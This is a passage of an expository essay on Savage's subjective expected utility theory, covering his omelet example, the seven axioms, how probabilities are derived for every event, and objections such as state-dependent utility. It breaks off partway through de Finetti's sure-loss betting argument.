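# Subjective expected utility and whether every state of the world must have a probability

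## States, acts and consequences

Subjective expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and in much of statistics and philosophy. It holds that a person with consistent preferences acts as if she gave every event that bears on her choice a probability, and every outcome a utility (a number for how much she values it). She then picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the option's possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities are her own, and someone else with the same information may hold different ones without either of them being unreasonable.

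The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its usual form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He offered it mainly as a standard of consistency, comparable to logic, that people can use to check their decisions. He thought it was only a crude prediction of how people behave.

### The omelet

Savage introduced the terms state, act and consequence with the example of a cook making an omelet. She has already broken five good eggs into a bowl and must either use or waste a sixth. She cannot tell from the outside whether the sixth egg is rotten. She has three options, and the result of each depends on whether it is.

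| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

The two columns are states of the world. Savage defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". The egg's colour and history are not relevant because they don't affect breakfast, so "good" and "rotten" are description enough. The number of states grows quickly with the number of things the cook is unsure about. If the cook doubts every egg in a dozen, there are 2¹² = 4,096 states, one for each possible set of rotten eggs.

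An event is a set of states, and it happens when the true state belongs to that set. If each of a dozen eggs is either good or rotten, there are 4,096 states. The event "exactly one egg is rotten" contains 12 of them. If only one of the eggs is brown, the event "the brown egg is rotten" contains 2,048.

Each cell of the table contains a consequence, which is anything that may happen to the person and that she cares about. Savage defined consequences very broadly, including money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God.

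An act is a row of the table or, more formally, a function that assigns a consequence to every state. If *f* is the act of breaking the egg into the bowl, then *f*(good) is a six-egg omelet and *f*(rotten) is no omelet. Two acts with the same consequence in every state count as one act. Savage treated a chain of decisions as a single act, chosen at the start, that covers everything that might come up later. If the cook cares about what to eat instead of a ruined omelet, "break it into the bowl" is incomplete. "Break it into the bowl, and if that goes wrong have toast" is an act, and the same plan with a restaurant instead of toast is another.

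### Putting numbers on it

Write *p*(*s*) for the probability of a state *s*, and *u* for utility. For a finite list of states, the expected utility of an act *f* is

EU(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over all the states. In *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, a set of lecture notes, breaking the egg into the bowl has utility 5 if the egg is good and −1 if it is rotten, while using a second dish has utility 4 or 3. The extra washing-up therefore costs 1. The notes omit the option of throwing the egg away, but on the same scale a five-egg omelet with nothing extra to wash should be worth 4, and perhaps 3 if a good egg went to waste. Let *p* now stand for the probability that the egg is good.

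| Act | Utility if good | Utility if rotten | Expected utility | At *p* = 0.3 | At *p* = 0.6 | At *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 5 | −1 | 6*p* − 1 | 0.8 | 2.6 | **4.4** |
| Saucer | 4 | 3 | 3 + *p* | 3.3 | **3.6** | 3.9 |
| Throw away | 3 | 4 | 4 − *p* | **3.7** | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Setting 4 − *p* equal to 3 + *p* gives *p* = 0.5, and setting 3 + *p* equal to 6*p* − 1 gives *p* = 0.8. So the cook should throw the egg away if *p* is below 0.5, use the saucer if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and break the egg straight into the bowl if it is above 0.8. The lecture notes put the probability at 0.8, where bowl and saucer tie. The saucer is worth washing only because she doesn't know the egg's state, since she would use the bowl if she knew the egg was good and throw it away if she knew it was rotten.

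The utilities have a definite meaning because they can be measured by comparing an outcome with a lottery between a better outcome and a worse one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes this method, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later took up. On the cook's scale, 3 lies two thirds of the way from −1 to 5, so she must be indifferent between a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash and a lottery that gives her a two-thirds chance of the perfect six-egg omelet and a one-third chance of no omelet.

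The zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes none of her choices. The relative distances between utilities do matter, so ranking the consequences is not enough. If the perfect omelet were worth 15 instead of 5, the order of the consequences would stay the same, but the bowl would be the best act whenever the probability of a good egg was at least about 0.29, and the saucer would never be the best act.

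### When the cook does not know what an act will do

So far the cook has known what each act would lead to in each state. Savage also considered a cook who is unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, so the cell for "bowl, rotten" seems to have no definite entry. He solved this by splitting the states. The egg is good or rotten, and a rotten egg would or would not spoil the omelet, which makes four states instead of two and gives every cell a definite entry. The cook's doubt about what her act would do becomes a doubt about which state is true, and she can assign probabilities to these states as she would to any others.

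This can change what she ought to do. Suppose she thinks the egg has a 0.7 probability of being good. In the original table, the bowl then has an expected utility of 3.2 and the saucer 3.7, so she should use the saucer. Now suppose she also thinks a rotten egg has an even chance of doing no harm, and she assigns the edible result a utility of 4. The bowl's expected utility is then 0.7 × 5 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.15 × (−1) = 3.95, which is higher than the saucer's 3.7, so she should use the bowl.

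Savage wrote that it seemed to him "obvious that this solution works in the greatest generality", though he added that a thorough analysis might not be trivial. The cook could split her states because she had thought to ask whether a bad egg spoils an omelet. It is less clear what she should do about a question she has not thought of.

### Three meanings of probability

A probability of 0.7 that this particular egg is good could mean several things, and the British economist Ken Binmore (2017) works with three of these meanings in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*.

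Objective probability here means long-run frequency, such as how often a die shows a six or a roulette ball lands on black. Savage objected that such probabilities fit only events that repeat. The cook's egg is already good or already rotten, and on a strict frequency view the proposition that it is good has probability 1 or 0, or none at all. Bruno de Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, raised a sharper objection to defining probability as the limit of a frequency over infinitely many trials. People care about only finitely many trials, and one can change any finite number of results without changing the limit. The limit is therefore compatible with any results in the trials on which people actually bet.

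Subjective probability is what a person's choices reveal. If a cook with the utilities above chooses the saucer, her probability that the egg is good lies between 0.5 and 0.8, whatever she might say about it. She need not be well informed. Binmore gives the example of a gambler who feels lucky and bets consistently at roulette, revealing probabilities that differ from the wheel's true frequencies. If the gambler's bets satisfy Savage's conditions, those probabilities are as legitimate as anyone's. De Finetti held that all probability is subjective and, as the philosopher Joseph Berkovitz explains, rejected even the idea that subjective probabilities are guesses at objective ones.

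Logical probability is the degree of belief that the evidence objectively warrants, and it is the same for everyone who has that evidence. Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability*, attributed this view to the economist John Maynard Keynes. A working theory of logical probability would be very useful, since it would settle how far any body of data supports any hypothesis. Binmore doubts that one is possible if degrees of belief have to be ordinary probabilities. Savage also did not believe that reasonable people with the same evidence must agree, though he admitted that he had no strong argument for his pessimism. His own theory concerns subjective probability, so a person can satisfy it completely and still be badly wrong about the world.

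Economists often draw a different distinction, between risk and uncertainty, which comes from Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for chances that can be measured and "uncertainty" for those that cannot. The chance of rolling a six can be worked out from the die. An insurer has to estimate the chance that a building will burn down, using records of similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to extend his factory can do neither, because his situation is too unusual to be grouped usefully with others.

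On Knight's account, the manufacturer forms an estimate and a view of how likely it is to be right. Knight thought that in an isolated case, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to the manufacturer's conduct. The manufacturer may well have a probability in Savage's sense, though he has no table of frequencies to support it.

### What each theory starts from

In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern took objective probabilities as given and derived utility from preferences. Their decision maker chooses between gambles whose odds she knows, as in a casino. They proved that if her preferences among such gambles meet certain consistency conditions, she chooses as if she were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

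Ramsey and de Finetti had worked in the other direction. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain the idea with a betting game. John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens, and Patrick then decides which of the two buys the ticket and which sells it. Suppose John's probability for the event is 0.25. If he names $10, he may have to sell for $10 something he thinks worth $25. If he names $40, he may have to buy it for too much. Only a price of $25 protects him, and by naming it he reveals his probability. Ramsey and de Finetti proved that a person's prices for a range of events protect him from a certain overall loss exactly when they obey the ordinary rules of probability. The game takes for granted that money measures value, which is plausible only for small stakes. (The division of labour is a little too neat in Ramsey's case, since he also had the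 lottery method for measuring utility.)

Savage started with a person's preferences between acts and used a short list of axioms about those preferences to derive probabilities and utilities together. Because his theory does not require known odds, it applies to horse races as well as to roulette. Pawitan and Lee point out that it also applies to a race that has already finished, as long as the bettor has not heard the result. Similarly, the cook's egg is already good or rotten, but she does not yet know which.

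### Bayes' rule and the list of states

Probabilities should change when evidence arrives. The probability of *E* given *F* is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of *F*. Bayes' rule follows directly:

P(*E* | *F*) = P(*F* | *E*) · P(*E*) / P(*F*).

The prior is P(*E*), the probability of *E* before the evidence comes in. In Binmore's example, Alice wins if a fair die shows three or less, so her prior probability of winning is 1/2. She then learns that the number is odd. Two of the three winning numbers are odd, so P(odd | win) is 2/3, while P(odd) is 1/2. Her new probability of winning is (2/3 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 2/3. Counting gives the same answer, because in a long series of rolls about half come up odd, and about two thirds of those are a 1 or a 3. Subjective probabilities have no such series to count, so Savage had to justify the rule by a separate argument from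 his axioms.

Bayes' rule only moves probability among states that are already on the list, and it cannot add new ones. When Alice learns that the die landed on an odd number, she rules out 2, 4 and 6 and scales up the probabilities of 1, 3 and 5 so that they sum to 1.

The assumption that every state can be listed hardly matters for dice and omelets, but it might matter elsewhere. Binmore remarks that nobody would blame Isaac Newton for not considering that a photon might be in two places at once. Knight also allowed for occurrences so unexpected that they hardly count as errors of judgment. De Finetti observed that any event *E* can be divided further, into "*E* and *A*" and "*E* and not *A*", so a list of elementary cases is complete only relative to a particular problem. The cook's two states, or four, are enough for making breakfast. What should a rational person do if she cannot list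 all the states, or if she can list them but has no good ground for assigning probabilities to some of them?

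## Savage's axioms and how they yield a probability for every event

Savage took the list of states as given. He proved that if a person's preferences satisfy seven axioms, P1 to P7, then there is a probability *P* and a utility *u* such that she likes act *f* at least as much as act *g* if and only if EU(*f*) ≥ EU(*g*). *P* assigns a probability to every event made up of those states, including events about which she has no evidence. *P* is unique, and *u* is unique except for its zero point and unit.

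The notation *f* ≽ *g* means that she likes *f* at least as much as *g*, and *f* ≻ *g* means that she strictly prefers *f*. The act [*f* if *A*, else *g*] has the consequences of *f* in the states where event *A* happens and the consequences of *g* in all other states. The letters *x*, *y*, *w* and *z* stand for consequences, and each also stands for the constant act that leads to that consequence in every state.

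### The seven axioms

P1: *f* ≽ *g* or *g* ≽ *f*; and if *f* ≽ *g* and *g* ≽ *h*, then *f* ≽ *h*.

Under P1, the cook can compare any two acts (completeness), and her comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity), so all acts fall into one ranking, with ties allowed. If she prefers the saucer to the bowl and the bowl to throwing the egg away, she prefers the saucer to throwing the egg away. Savage wrote that a circle in his own preferences made him uncomfortable in much the same way as a contradiction in his beliefs. He was less firm about completeness, and saw some appeal in letting a person find two acts incomparable, since people do waver. But he guessed that a theory built that way would lose much power and gain little realism.

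P2: [*f* if *A*, else *h*] ≽ [*g* if *A*, else *h*] exactly when [*f* if *A*, else *k*] ≽ [*g* if *A*, else *k*].

Under P2, the sure-thing principle, states in which two acts have the same consequence do not affect the preference between them. Pawitan and Lee illustrate it with a race between three horses. If a bettor would rather have $100 on horse 1 than on horse 2, she would also rather have $100 on "1 or 3" than on "2 or 3", because horse 3 pays the same on both tickets. P2 also gives a meaning to preference "given *A*", which is her preference between the two acts once they are changed to have the same consequences outside *A*. It does not matter which consequences they share there.

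Savage introduced the idea with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republican would win the next election, would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would win, and therefore buys it. Pawitan and Lee object that this story has two acts, while P2 involves four. But Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) prove in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that, for anyone who satisfies P1, P2 is equivalent to a rule much like the businessman's: if *f* is at least as good as *g* given each event in a partition of the states, *f* is at least as good overall. Many people also violate P2 when they bet on Ellsberg's urn, whose contents they only partly know.

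P3: if *A* is not null, then [*x* if *A*, else *f*] ≽ [*y* if *A*, else *f*] exactly when *x* ≽ *y*.

Her ranking of consequences is the same whichever event happens. If she prefers $10 to $5, she prefers "$10 if it rains" to "$5 if it rains". An event is null if she is indifferent between all acts given that event. The axiom lets us call one prize better than another without mentioning the state.

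Savage considered an apparent exception. Before a picnic, a person can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. He prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if he learned there would be no water nearby. Savage replied that consequences, in his sense, are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim, rather than owning a bathing suit. Learning that there is no water does not change how the person ranks these consequences.

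P4: if *x* ≻ *y* and *w* ≻ *z*, then [*x* if *A*, else *y*] ≽ [*x* if *B*, else *y*] exactly when [*w* if *A*, else *z*] ≽ [*w* if *B*, else *z*].

Under P4, a person's choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the prize. If she would rather bet on the brown egg being good than on the white one when the prize is a dollar, she would make the same choice when the prize is a penny. This makes it possible to infer from her bet which event she considers more likely. Savage admitted that a person may think harder about a dollar than about a penny, and he dealt with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort.

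P5: *x* ≻ *y* for some *x* and *y*.

Savage assumes that the person prefers at least one prize to another, such as a dollar to nothing. This excludes anyone who doesn't care what happens to her, because her choices would reveal nothing about her probabilities.

Under P6, if *f* ≻ *g*, then for any consequence *x* one can divide the states into finitely many events *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ such that, for each *A*ᵢ, [*x* if *A*ᵢ, else *f*] ≻ *g* and *f* ≻ [*x* if *A*ᵢ, else *g*].

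Under P6, however good or bad a consequence *x* is, there are events so unlikely that attaching *x* to any one of them does not overturn a strict preference. Someone who prefers $100 to $50 still prefers the $100 when taking it would bring a catastrophe if a coin landed heads a hundred times in a row. P6 supplies the small events from which Savage builds numerical probabilities. It also rules out infinitely good and infinitely bad consequences. Pascal thought salvation infinitely good, so he would have had to reject the axiom. Savage remarked that immediate death, which people also call infinitely bad, is not infinitely bad for anyone who would cross the street to greet a friend, since crossing carries a small risk of being killed.

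Under P7, if *f* ≽ *g*(*s*) given *A* for every state *s* in *A*, then *f* ≽ *g* given *A*. The same holds with ≼ in place of ≽.

Under P7, if a person likes an act *f* at least as much as every possible consequence of an act *g*, she likes *f* at least as much as *g*. For example, someone who would choose a salaried job over each sum that a business might earn should choose the job over the business. P7 is needed only when an act has infinitely many possible consequences.

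### From bets to an ordering of events

Savage's first step was to define "more likely" by means of bets. A person is holding a brown egg and a white one. An investigator offers her a dollar if she picks one of them and it turns out to be good. Whatever happens, the investigator will also exchange both eggs for two that are certainly good, so nothing except the dollar depends on her guess. If she picks the brown egg, then for her "the brown egg is good" is at least as likely as "the white egg is good". In general, *A* is at least as likely as *B* when

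[*x* if *A*, else *y*] ≽ [*x* if *B*, else *y*], where *x* ≻ *y*.

P5 guarantees that there is such a pair of prizes, and P4 that any other pair would give the same answer. From P1 to P5 it follows that this relation

- ranks all events, without circles,
- puts no event below the impossible event, and puts the certain event strictly above it,
- does not change when one adds the same extra states to both sides: if *C* has no state in common with *A* or *B*, then *A* is at least as likely as *B* exactly when "*A* or *C*" is at least as likely as "*B* or *C*".

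The last property is P2 applied to bets. Savage explained it in terms of a consolation prize. If both tickets also win when *C* happens, that gives the bettor no reason to switch tickets.

Probabilities have all these properties, and Bruno de Finetti conjectured that any ordering of finitely many states' events that has them comes from some probability. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg (1959) showed that he was wrong. Their example, as van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, present it, has five states. These could be the five possible winners of a horse race, *a* to *e*. A bettor makes four judgments about who will win:

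| Less likely | More likely |
|---|---|
| *c* | *a* or *b* |
| *b* or *d* | *a* or *c* |
| *a* or *e* | *b* or *c* |
| *a*, *b* or *c* | *d* or *e* |

Suppose that she has probabilities for the five horses, and add up each column. Both columns contain *a*, *b* and *c* twice each and *d* and *e* once each, so their totals are equal. But each entry on the left is supposed to be smaller than the entry beside it, which would make the left total smaller, so no probabilities fit the four judgments. Yet Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved that these judgments belong to a ranking of all 32 events that has every property on the list above. If the bettor cares only about winning or losing a single fixed prize, her preferences can therefore satisfy P1 to P5 even though no probabilities fit them.

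For finite sets of states, the logician Dana Scott stated the condition that closes this gap. It applies to two equally long lists of events when each state belongs to as many events on one list as on the other. If every event on the first list is at most as likely as its partner on the second, then each event must be exactly as likely as its partner. The bettor's judgments violate this condition. It is reasonable, but it is harder to grasp at a glance than P1 to P5, and it covers lists of every length. In his 1954 book, Savage recorded de Finetti's question as open. His own proof did not depend on the answer because he assumed a much larger set of states.

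### Measuring the probability of rain

Applied to bets, P6 implies that if *A* is more likely than *B*, one can cut the states into finitely many pieces so small that *B* together with any one piece is still less likely than *A*. Savage defended this by asking his reader to imagine tossing a coin *n* times, which has 2ⁿ possible sequences of heads and tails. If the reader would rather bet on *A* than on *B*, he can choose a coin, not necessarily a fair one, and a number of tosses such that, for every sequence, he would still rather bet on *A* than on "*B* or this sequence".

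A fair coin makes the measurement easier to follow. Suppose a person is indifferent between betting on any two sequences of heads and tails of the same length, and she wants to know her probability for rain tomorrow. She compares a ticket that pays $100 if it rains with tickets that pay $100 if the coin produces one of several named sequences.

| Tosses | Winning sequences | Which ticket she prefers | Her probability for rain is between |
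|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 2 | coin | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 of 4 | rain | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 of 8 | coin | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 5 of 16 | coin | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 5 | 9 of 32 | rain | 0.28125 and 0.3125 |
| 6 | 19 of 64 | rain | 0.296875 and 0.3125 |

Each answer halves the interval. If she would rather bet on rain than on a set of 307 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses, but would rather bet on a set of 308 than on rain, her probability of rain is between 0.2998 and 0.3008, and she never has to name a number herself.

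Denti's lecture notes *Subjective Expected Utility* (2015) give the general rule. We divide the states into 2ⁿ equally likely pieces and let *k*(*n*) be the number for which *B* is less likely than *k*(*n*) pieces together but at least as likely as *k*(*n*) − 1 of them. Then *P*(*B*) is the limit of *k*(*n*)/2ⁿ as *n* grows. In the example, *k*(10) is 308. Most of the work in the proof is checking that the numbers found this way add up properly and reproduce the original ranking of events.

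De Finetti assumed that one can divide the states into as many equally likely pieces as one likes. Savage thought that such an axiom could be criticized as "flagrantly ad hoc", though it would be more acceptable if the person firmly believed some coin to be fair. He derived the equal pieces from P6 instead. Given P1 to P6, one can split any event into two equally likely halves, split the halves again, and so on, even if the person does not believe that any coin is fair.

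This also resolves the case of the five-horse bettor. If she has to rank bets on her horses alongside bets on long runs of tosses, and P6 holds, she must either violate one of the first five axioms or give up one of her four judgments.

### Finite additivity, and states with probability zero

Savage's probability is finitely additive. If *A* and *B* cannot both happen, then *P*(*A* or *B*) = *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*), and the same rule holds for any finite number of mutually exclusive events. Most of modern probability theory also assumes countable additivity, which extends the rule to an infinite sequence of such events.

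Savage agreed with de Finetti that countable additivity should not be an axiom. He knew of no argument that a person who violates it is unreasonable, and many people find it natural to think of a whole number drawn "at random", with no number favoured. Each number then has probability 0, while the even numbers together have probability 1/2. Countable additivity rules this out, because infinitely many zeros add up to 0, but the probability of drawing some number is 1. It also fits badly with giving a probability to every set of states, because of the non-measurable sets that Binmore later used.

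Adding a condition on preferences gives countable additivity. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) state the condition in *Savage for dummies and experts*. Take a good prize, a bad prize, and a sequence of events, each contained in the one before, with no state common to all of them. Any act better than the bad prize must also be better than a bet on some event far enough along the sequence. The random whole number violates this condition. No number is greater than every *n*, so the events "the number is greater than *n*" have no state common to all of them. But each has probability 1, so a bet on the event never gets worse as *n* grows.

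In Savage's theory, every state has probability zero. If some state had a probability of 0.01, every division of the states into events would include one with a probability of at least 0.01, and P6 would fail. For example, a state might specify the results of an endless series of fair coin tosses. The probability of that exact series is at most 1/2ⁿ for every *n*, so it is 0. One such series will still occur, so an event with probability zero is not necessarily impossible.

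The mathematician Bernard Koopman held that possible events should always rank above impossible ones. For example, a given mathematical point on a marksman's bullet might hit a given mathematical line on a wall, but the bullet cannot hit nothing at all. Savage answered that nobody would distinctly prefer to stake a gain on hitting the line rather than on the impossible event, and that points and lines are idealizations. A dot, by contrast, has some positive probability of hitting a thin band.

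For the same reason, P6 cannot hold if the list of states is finite, as Denti points out. So, strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover the cook whose only states are "good" and "rotten". To apply it, she has to add something like a series of coin tosses to each state, even though the coin has nothing to do with her breakfast.

### From probabilities to utilities

Once every event has a probability, Savage could treat acts as lotteries. He first proved that a person who satisfies the axioms is indifferent between any two acts that lead to the same finite list of consequences with the same probabilities. If her probability for rain is 0.3, then $100 in case of rain is worth the same to her as $100 in case of any other event with probability 0.3. Every lottery also corresponds to some act, because there are events of every probability from 0 to 1. The cook's lottery with a two-thirds chance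 of a perfect omelet, used to measure her utilities, is now an act too. Her preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so by their theorem she has a utility function.

This covers acts with finitely many consequences. Savage constructed an example to show why P7 is needed for acts with infinitely many. The consequences are the numbers from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and each number is its own utility. A person values an act at its expected utility plus a bonus. The bonus is the limit, as a margin shrinks to zero, of the probability that the consequence is within that margin of 1. If an act has finitely many consequences, the best of them is below 1 by some fixed margin, so the bonus is zero and the person ranks such acts by expected utility.

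Acts *f* and *g* depend on a whole number *n* drawn at random, as before. Act *f* gives 0 if *n* is odd and 1 − 1/*n* if it is even. Its expected utility is 1/2 and its bonus is 1/2, so she values it at 1, which is more than she values getting any consequence for certain. Act *g* differs only in giving 1/2 when *n* is odd. Its expected utility is 3/4 and its bonus is 1/2, so she values it at 5/4. She therefore prefers *f* to every consequence of *g*, yet prefers *g* to *f*. Her preferences satisfy P1 to P6 but not P7.

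In 1954 Savage chose not to require that utility have upper and lower limits, because unlimited utilities simplify many statistical problems. He and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn later found that P7, together with P1 to P6, already implies such limits. Savage said this surprised him.

### Why no event escapes

The same measurement works for any event, not just rain. In Savage's theory, every function from states to consequences is an act, whether or not anyone could carry it out. So for any set of states *A*, "$100 if *A*, else nothing" is an act, and completeness requires the person to compare it with each of the coin tickets. Those comparisons give the person's probability for *A*.

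Suppose the event is the election of a left-handed mayor next year in a village she has never heard of. At each step she must prefer the mayor ticket, prefer the coin ticket or be indifferent. She cannot decline to answer or use indifference as a way of declining. If she says she is indifferent between the mayor ticket and a coin ticket with a 1/16 chance, and also between the mayor ticket and one with a 1/4 chance, transitivity implies that she is indifferent between a 1/16 chance and a 1/4 chance of the same $100, but she obviously prefers the 1/4 chance.

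Savage suggested a way to distinguish indifference from an inability to choose. If a person is indifferent between two acts, adding any bonus to one of them, however small, should settle her choice. A person who has no idea about the mayor may still be unable to choose when the ticket comes with an extra cent.

The conclusion that every event has a probability comes from two assumptions, that there is a bet on every event and that she can rank all bets. Anyone who wants to leave some events without a probability has to give up one or the other. Savage did not insist on the first. He wrote that his theory would work just as well for a narrower family of events, with the acts restricted to match, and that he might mildly have preferred this if it had not complicated the exposition. But he was thinking of bizarre mathematical sets, not events like the mayor's election, for which evidence is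 missing.

The theorem also covers only events that the states are detailed enough to describe. If the cook's states specify only whether the egg is good or rotten and how her coin tosses land, none of her acts is a bet on whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet, so she has no probability for that even though she violates none of the axioms.

### Which axioms are norms?

If the axioms are to show that a reasonable person has probabilities, it matters whether a reasonable person could reject them. P1 to P4 and P7 are claims about how preferences ought to fit together, which is the right kind of claim even if one disagrees with them. P6 in part rules out anything being infinitely good or bad, which is also a claim about preferences. But it also requires enough states to cut into tiny pieces, and it is hard to see how a person could be irrational because her problem has too few states. The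 philosopher Patrick Suppes (1974) made this objection to the standard theories generally in *The Measurement of Belief*, where he held that their structural axioms "cannot be regarded as axioms of pure rationality".

Abdellaoui and Wakker distinguish P1 to P5 from P6 mathematically. Everyone who maximizes subjective expected utility satisfies P1 to P5, but some maximizers violate P6, such as someone who faces six equally likely states and always chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

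Without richness of some kind, there may be no probabilities that fit a person's choices, as the five-horse race shows, or there may be many. If her bets show only that she thinks the egg is more likely to be good than rotten, then a probability of 0.51 that it is good fits her choices, and so does 0.99. I think the most natural reply on Savage's behalf is that coin tosses can easily supply the richness.

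Anyone can add a series of coin tosses to her decision problem, and it would be strange if she had a probability for rain only when the problem included them.

Abdellaoui and Wakker also show how far one can weaken P6, replacing it with two conditions. The first is that there is no infinite sequence of equally likely, mutually exclusive, non-null events, which holds under any probability. The second is that if improving the consequence throughout an event *B* would change an act from worse than another to better than it, there must be a part of *B* on which the same improvement makes the two acts equally good. These conditions allow some finite lists of states, including the six equally likely ones. Without any richness condition, the axioms become much more complicated and may require infinitely many conditions.

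Economists more often take a shortcut that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. As HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* explains, their acts lead in each state to a lottery with known odds instead of a definite consequence. A bet on a horse might pay out in roulette tickets. A person's probability that the horse will win is the chance on the roulette wheel that she finds exactly as good as the bet. The list of states can be finite, and the axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's together with a version of P5 and the rule that an act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Unlike Savage's theory, this one assumes from the outset that some probabilities are objective. It still requires a complete ranking and includes a bet on every event, so it too gives every event a probability.

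### Constant acts

Savage also assumed, without listing it as an axiom, that there is a constant act for every consequence. P3 and P4 both rely on these acts to rank prizes. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, object that many of them make no sense. If a traveller decides to fly to a nearby city, one possible consequence is "arriving by plane at a certain time". The corresponding constant act would have her arrive by plane at that time even in states where the flight is cancelled. Likewise, the cook would need an act that gives her an omelet made from six good eggs even when the sixth egg is rotten.

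Gaifman and Liu prove that, for acts with finitely many consequences, two constant acts are enough, provided that the agent is not indifferent between them. They also remove Savage's requirement that if each event in an infinite sequence is on the list of events, then the event that at least one of them happens is on it too. Savage found this requirement peculiar in a theory that does not assume countable additivity, but he saw no way to avoid it. Because their assumptions are weaker, Gaifman and Liu assign utilities only to consequences that some act could really bring about, and they do not extend the result to acts with infinitely many consequences. They think this is all that a realistic theory of decision needs.

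### When the value of a prize depends on the state

The theorem's conclusion that only one probability fits a person's choices holds only if a consequence has the same utility in every state. Pawitan and Lee mention health insurance as a case where utility may differ between states, since money can be worth more or less to a person when she is ill. Suppose a woman ranks acts by 0.2 times the money she gets if she falls ill plus 0.8 times the money she gets if she stays well. Each row of the table describes a person who makes exactly these choices.

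| Probability of illness | Value of a dollar when ill | Value of a dollar when well | Weight on money when ill | Weight on money when well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.9 |

The weights are the probabilities multiplied by the values. In every row the second weight is four times the first, so all three people rank all acts the same way. Savage's theorem therefore assigns each of them a 0.2 probability of falling ill. But the woman in the second row believes this probability is 0.5. Her weights differ because she has less use for money when she is ill.

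Checking the axioms does not reveal this. All three women prefer more money to less in either state, as P3 requires, and which bets they prefer does not depend on the size of the prize, as P4 requires. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions*, proves a similar result for a different class of acts: without a separate measurement of utility, choices reveal only the product of probability and utility. One can raise the probability and lower the utility to compensate without changing any choice.

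Savage's offer to exchange the eggs avoids the problem in that case, because it leaves the person with good eggs whatever happens. Nobody can make a similar offer about an illness. Savage could instead have said, as he did about the bathing suit, that the woman has described her consequences too coarsely, and that "a dollar while ill" and "a dollar while well" differ. But then no act can give her "a dollar while ill" in every state, since in some states she is well. If every consequence mentions her health, she has no constant acts, and even Gaifman and Liu's version of the theorem requires two.

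## The view that every event should have a probability

Savage's theorem is about people who satisfy his axioms. A stronger view is that everyone ought to satisfy them, however little they know about the matter, and so ought to have a probability for every event. De Finetti held this view, as did the British statistician Dennis Lindley, who spoke of "the inevitability of probability" (Lindley 1990). It is also the standard view in economics. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, describes the rational agent of economic models as someone who has probabilistic beliefs about whatever she does not know, revises them by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility.

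### One has to choose anyway

A homeowner who has no idea how likely a flood is must still either buy flood insurance or go without. Going without makes sense only if a flood is unlikely enough. She cannot avoid the choice by refusing to think about how likely a flood is, so she may as well judge that carefully.

The same applies to the left-handed mayor of the unknown village. If a person can have either the mayor ticket or a coin ticket for free, she will take one, because refusing both leaves her with nothing. Her choice then suggests which ticket she thinks is more likely to win.

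The person might protest that she knows nothing about the village. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, argued that no one is ever completely ignorant about a real quantity, because understanding what the quantity is already means knowing something about it. She has never heard of the village, but she knows that roughly one adult in ten is left-handed.

Savage defined preference by choices of this kind, not by what people report about their feelings. Loosely, a person prefers *f* to *g* if she would decide on *f* when those were her only options and she had to take one. One difficulty is that making one choice can change later ones. A hot man who has picked a swim over a shower and a beer can no longer choose between a shower and a beer alone, since he now has the swim as well. The statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested having the man rank all three. The investigator then draws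 two at random and gives him whichever he ranked higher. This gives him a reason to rank them honestly, and one ranking reveals all three comparisons.

But a forced choice may not express any opinion. Savage accepted that if a person finds two acts equivalent, we should infer nothing from which one she takes. Someone with no view about the mayor might take the mayor ticket today and the coin ticket tomorrow. A person can also choose every time without her choices fitting together. Many people who bet on Ellsberg's urn choose readily, but no single probability fits their choices. Forced choice therefore supports completeness at most, and the case for probabilities also needs an argument that choices should fit together.

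### The sure loss

De Finetti's argument uses the betting game described earlier, in which a person names a price for a ticket and an opponent decides whether she buys or sells it at that price. Suppose she names a price of $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, and $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if it does not. The opponent sells her both.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket, bought for $40 | +$60 | −$40 |
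| No-rain ticket, bought for $70 | −$70 | +$30 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 |

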